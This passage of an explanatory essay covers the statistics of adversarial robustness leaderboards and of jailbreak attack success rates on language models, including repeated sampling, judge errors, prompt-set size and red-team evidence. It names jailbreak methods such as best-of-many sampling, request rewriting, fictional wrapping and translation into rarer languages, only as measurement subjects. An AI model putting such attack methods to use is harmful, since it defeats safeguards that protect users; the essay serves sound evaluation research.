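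### Two decimals or fewer

The best argument for reporting two decimals is that they give the exact count. On a test set of 10,000 images, 73.71% means that the model classified 7,371 correctly under attack, and anyone who repeats the evaluation can check that count to within an image or two. Rounding to whole points would hide the small drops that stronger attacks produce, and it would turn the 0.02-point gap between 66.49% and 66.51% into a full point. Croce and colleagues evaluate submitted networks themselves to check that results are reproducible, which requires the exact figure.

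The argument against reporting scores to two decimal places is that readers assume robustness is known that precisely. A score of 73.71% has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, which is 44 times the 0.01-point step of its last digit.

Rounding has one advantage in a contest with hidden labels, because participants can learn something about the test set from each exact score. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which a participant submits many random sets of answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. The combined answers score well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on new data. Rounding would not offer this protection for CIFAR-10, because its labels are public.

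On balance, the decimals are worth keeping, with an interval beside them. The rank column does more harm, because a gap of one image can put two models a whole place apart, and the ranks don't show how small that gap is.

### Better tables and a minimum gap for records

The most useful change would be to publish the per-image results, which the maintainers already produce whenever they run AutoAttack. The website could then test every pair of networks with Holm's or Bonferroni's correction and show a range of possible ranks for each network instead of a single rank. It could also let readers choose two networks and see the interval for the difference in their robust accuracy.

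A second possibility is to require a minimum gap for a new record, as Blum and Hardt's Ladder method does for contests. The organiser chooses a step size η. If a submission beats the current best by more than η, it becomes the new best, and the leaderboard shows its score rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, the old best score stays. Several small improvements can still add up to a record, because each submission is compared with the last accepted best. To rank everyone, the organiser can run one copy of the procedure for each place in the table.

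Another version needs no fixed step size. It requires the new submission to lead the current best by more than one paired standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the image-by-image differences between them. If the two disagree on 10% of 10,000 images, the lead must be at least 32 images. Blum and Hardt describe this as a test at roughly the 15% level, so it is lenient. Requiring 1.96 standard errors would raise the minimum to 62 images.

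The choice of rule matters for some past records. The 69-image lead of 2021 would have passed both rules if the networks disagreed on 10% of images. The later improvement from 70.69% to 71.07%, or 38 images, would have passed the lenient rule but failed the strict one. But requiring a minimum gap needn't change a ranking much. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from the Kaggle contest under the lenient rule, only a few places in the top ten changed.

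The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is too weak to help with gaps of this size. The guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of test items, and for 10,000 items that term alone is 4.6 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that a participant with M accounts raises the number of test items needed in proportion to M. The guarantee also depends on the organiser controlling what participants learn about the test set. Developers of robust networks can run AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 test images as often as they like, so a minimum gap on the leaderboard can't stop them from tuning to those images.

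A minimum gap does not protect against a weak attack either. The filtered network's 157-image lead under AutoAttack would have easily passed both rules, but under the stronger attack it was 61 images behind the network it was built from.

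## Attack success rates of language models on a few hundred prompts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is any method that gets a model to answer one anyway. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test set that an attack gets the model to answer. Like robust accuracy, it depends on which items are in the test set and on how hard the attacker tries. But jailbreak test sets are 20 to 100 times smaller than CIFAR-10's, the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and somebody has to decide whether each answer was harmful.

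### Prompt sets of 100 to 500

Most sets of harmful prompts contain between 100 and 500 prompts (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*). MaliciousInstruct has 100, StrongREJECT 313, HarmBench 400 and AdvBench 520. Many researchers use only part of a set. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and note that researchers often explain their selection poorly or not at all.

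The table gives the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for a success rate of 50%. The last column gives the smallest gap in success rate between two models that McNemar's test would detect with 80% power if both models were tested on the same prompts and the attack outcomes differed on 20% of them.

| Prompts | 95% half-width | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 19.8 points |
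| 100 | 9.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 159 | 7.8 points | 9.9 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 5.6 points |

With 100 prompts, a five-point lead can never be significant under the exact McNemar test, even when the two models' results differ on only five prompts and all five favour the same model. According to Beyer and colleagues, few papers report any uncertainty.

Details of the set-up can change the result just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt template, character filter and numerical precision, and measured success rates from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation, reduced the rate to 47%.

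### One attempt or the best of many

A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. One-shot success is the share of requests that succeed on a single attempt, and best-of-K success is the share that succeed at least once in K attempts. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The same formula applies to restarts on an image.

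*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which scored 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring attack drew eight answers to each request under each of 49 generation settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 answers to be judged. The other attack got one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, because 0.99³⁹² is about 0.02. The two scores therefore can't show which attack is better.

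Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of the 100 MaliciousInstruct prompts under each of the 49 settings to find out how much of the 89% came from repetition. On the 13B model, one-shot success stayed near 20% under nearly all settings. Best-of-49 success rose steeply with temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many prompts, but more prompts went from almost no chance to a small one.

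Two sets of prompts can have the same one-shot success rate but very different best-of-49 success rates. Suppose that 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. Both rates are then 20%. If instead 16 prompts always succeed, 80 succeed 5% of the time and four never do, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 90%.

Sending the same request many times is a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 unmodified requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier study scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, although with a different judge. The gap is about eight prompts, so it would be significant only if the two methods had different outcomes on at most 16 of the 160 prompts.

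Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. On 50 requests to the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate 32 points higher than one that wraps it in a fictional story. The rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request, and the story attack only one. When both could draw five, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower. Neither gap is plausibly due to chance, even with 50 requests, so each ranking holds for the number of answers allowed. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

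Running thousands of attempts on every prompt takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) presents a method for predicting the success rate over many attempts from a few, and reports that some attacks change rank as the number of attempts increases. Such predictions depend on how many prompts have a very small chance of success, which a few attempts measure poorly.

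### What the judge's errors do to the score

An image classifier's output either matches the label or doesn't, but a judge has to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful. The judge is usually a second language model or a program that looks for refusal phrases. Because it can mistake harmless answers for harmful ones and vice versa, an attack success rate may be too high or too low, whereas measured robust accuracy can only be too high.

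Let α be the true one-shot success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as

expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second, so the measured success rates average 46% for the first model and 60% for the second.

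Adding prompts does not reduce this bias, because n does not appear in the formula. Sampling error shrinks as the test grows, but the false gap stays at 14 points. With 100 separate prompts per model, the gap is about two standard errors. With 10,000, it is about 20, and anyone running a significance test would conclude with near certainty that one of two equally safe models is safer.

A judge with the same error rates on both models causes less trouble. The expected gap is then the true gap times (TPR − FPR), so it shrinks but keeps its direction. Kaplan relies on this when comparing a model before and after retraining, and argues that a judge's constant biases cancel, but they cancel only in part. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% would turn a true ten-point change into six points.

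It is harder to assume that a judge has equal error rates across different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge, which reverses the order of the two models.

The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. Translating requests into less widely spoken languages ranked first, with 96.0% success, when a keyword program judged the answers, and last, with 2.7%, when the language model Qwen3 judged them. The keyword program counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

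False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer would have a best-of-392 success rate of 98%. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The keyword program counted 100% of the requests as successes and Qwen3 counted 50%, although both had found none on a single attempt. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. But the rise from zero to 50% could occur without judge errors. If every request had a 0.7% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each attempt, half would succeed within 100 attempts, and a single pass over all 50 would show no success about 70% of the time.

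*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labellers. The labellers rated 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts and its description of the ratings both support this figure.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. That result overstates how bad judges are in ordinary use, because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had recognised. But it does show that judges struggle with the answers that determine an attack's score. In one comparison, an attack that samples many answers had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

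### Correcting for the judge

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both error rates estimated from human-labelled answers. In one of its examples, the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones. This judge overestimates attack success rates below 75% and underestimates those above it. At exactly 75% the two kinds of error cancel, which is a small exception to the statement in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) that the raw score is unbiased only if the judge is perfect.

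The correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose this judge scores 500 answers, the true success rate is 50%, and people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers to estimate the judge's error rates. The raw score has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the corrected score has one of 5.8. With unlimited prompts, the corrected score would still have a standard error of 4.6 points, all of it from the 200 human labels. The labelled answers should come from the same model and attack as the scored ones, since the judge's error rates differ between models and between attacks.

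For a pass-or-fail test, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the score. If at most 5% of answers may be harmful, the adjusted limit is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × 5%, or 33% for the judge above. At that limit, most of the answers the judge flags would be false alarms.

### Noise from prompts and noise from answers

For AutoAttack on a deterministic image classifier, nearly all the chance error comes from the choice of images. Language models add a second source of error because their answers can vary from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature. The verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) changed at least once in those 20 runs for 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single answer matched the verdict from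 many answers 92.5% of the time.

Lowering the temperature reduces this noise but does not remove it. Across the five seeds, 13 to 24% of prompts changed verdict at temperature 1.0, and 5 to 12% still did at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to rounding differences on graphics processors and to the judge.

With K answers to each of n prompts, and pᵢ the chance that one answer to prompt i counts as a success, the variance of the average one-shot success rate is

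(variance of the pᵢ)/n + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/(nK).

The first term is prompt noise, which only more prompts can reduce. The second is answer noise, which either more prompts or more answers per prompt can reduce. In the earlier example with 16 prompts that always succeed and 80 that succeed 5% of the time, one answer per prompt gives a standard error of 4.0 points, and ten per prompt reduce it only to 3.5.

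When two models are compared on the same prompts, much of the prompt noise cancels, so answer noise makes up a larger share of the remaining error. If both models had exactly the chances in this example, ten answers per prompt would reduce the standard error of the difference from 2.8 points to 0.9. Wang similarly found that prompt noise in paired comparisons on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was typically less than half as large as answer noise.

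Kaplan also measured how much noise the judge adds. Scoring the same 600 answers twice gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and the judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variance in comparisons, so a steadier judge would barely improve precision. This check can't detect bias, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time adds no noise. Despite the low judge noise, the smallest shifts detectable on the study's 35 HarmBench questions were 11 to 23 points.

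### Which claims a clean test can support

A developer who finds no harmful answers in a test would like to conclude that the model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates when the number of prompts justifies such a conclusion. Suppose that a model's harm rate is either p or half of p. A clean result on n independent prompts has probability (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − p/2)ⁿ in the second, so it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

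Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The closer Λ is to zero, the stronger the evidence for the lower rate. Shifting the odds tenfold requires Λ to be at most 0.1, which takes about 4.6/p prompts. Kaur gives these minimum numbers of prompts:

| Claim after a clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
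| A model with harm rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for the first three claims at a harm rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.001%, shifting the odds tenfold would take nearly 900 times as many prompts. By the same formula, a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't shift the odds even twofold if the harm rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that might be this rare, but doesn't claim that any particular severe harm is, because nobody has measured the rates well.

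A test that finds no harmful answers gives an upper limit on the harm rate, by the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the rate is at most 0.57% with 95% confidence. This assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it flags only 76% of them, the limit rises to about 0.76%.

Kaur also calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench, but neither suite measures attack success. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench's 2,100 items are multiple-choice questions. HarmBench has 18.7% power and AdvBench 22.6%. Reaching 80% power with a two-sided test would take about 4,670 prompts per model if the models' results were independent. Pairing the results by prompt could reduce this to about 1,600 at best, if every prompt that gets a harmful response from the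 safer model also gets one from the other.

Kaur finds that, on 520 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. However, a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers and a 0.5% rate about three, so a single harmful answer favours the lower rate, as a clean result does. Only between harm rates of about 0.13% and 0.27% is a single harmful answer evidence for the higher rate and a clean result stronger evidence for the lower one.

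An attack that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger prompt set. Suppose an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, as much as a clean result on about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence of safety when it fails, however high its success rate. Kaur warns that a campaign counts as one trial even if it contains 100 prompts, because each prompt builds on the answers to earlier ones.

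### Hand-picked prompts

All these calculations treat prompts as random draws from a population, but people wrote or selected them. The ten prompts on political activities in the set of 160 were meant to violate OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues read them and judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be allowed for two. A high success rate on such prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

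The overall result also depends on the mix of topics. Requests for copyrighted text made up 112 of Larsen's 876 prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of these were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same verdict, compared with 22% of prompts about hacking. Adding or removing copyright prompts would therefore change the result even if the model stayed the same. Results for single topics are even less certain, because the set of 160 has only ten prompts per topic. A topic with no successes could still have a true rate of up to 26%.

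Many prompts are also variations on a few templates. If AdvBench's 520 prompts fell into groups of 25 similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a group, they would measure the success rate about as precisely as 153 independent prompts. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts resemble one another about three times as much as they resemble real user queries. Those queries came mainly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

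### What carries over from image benchmarks

Pairing works as it does for images, provided that both models are tested on the same prompts and the judge's errors are similar for both. With several answers per prompt, the difference on each prompt is between the two models' shares of answers in which the attack succeeds, so it can be a fraction instead of only −1, 0 or 1. The paired standard error that Miller recommends still applies, but it is calculated over prompts, not individual answers.

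Even careful reports can confuse the rate of harmful prompts with the rate of harmful answers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five answers sampled for each prompt. Kaur points out that this gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers, but no interval for the share of harmful answers among those users receive.

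Fixed attack budgets also work for language models, but a budget has to specify the number of answers, the generation settings and the rule for choosing among answers. Nguyen and colleagues add that attacks with the same number of answers can still use very different amounts of computation, since some use additional models or calculate gradients.

Per-item records are even more useful here than for images, though one bit per item is no longer enough. If s of N answers to a prompt succeeded, the chance that K of them, drawn at random, include at least one success is

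1 − C(N − s, K)/C(N, K).

If an attack succeeds in two of 100 answers to a prompt, its best-of-10 success rate on that prompt is 19%. Anyone with these counts can compare two attacks at any number of attempts up to N. Keeping the answers too, with restricted access if they are dangerous, would let researchers rescore them with a better judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.
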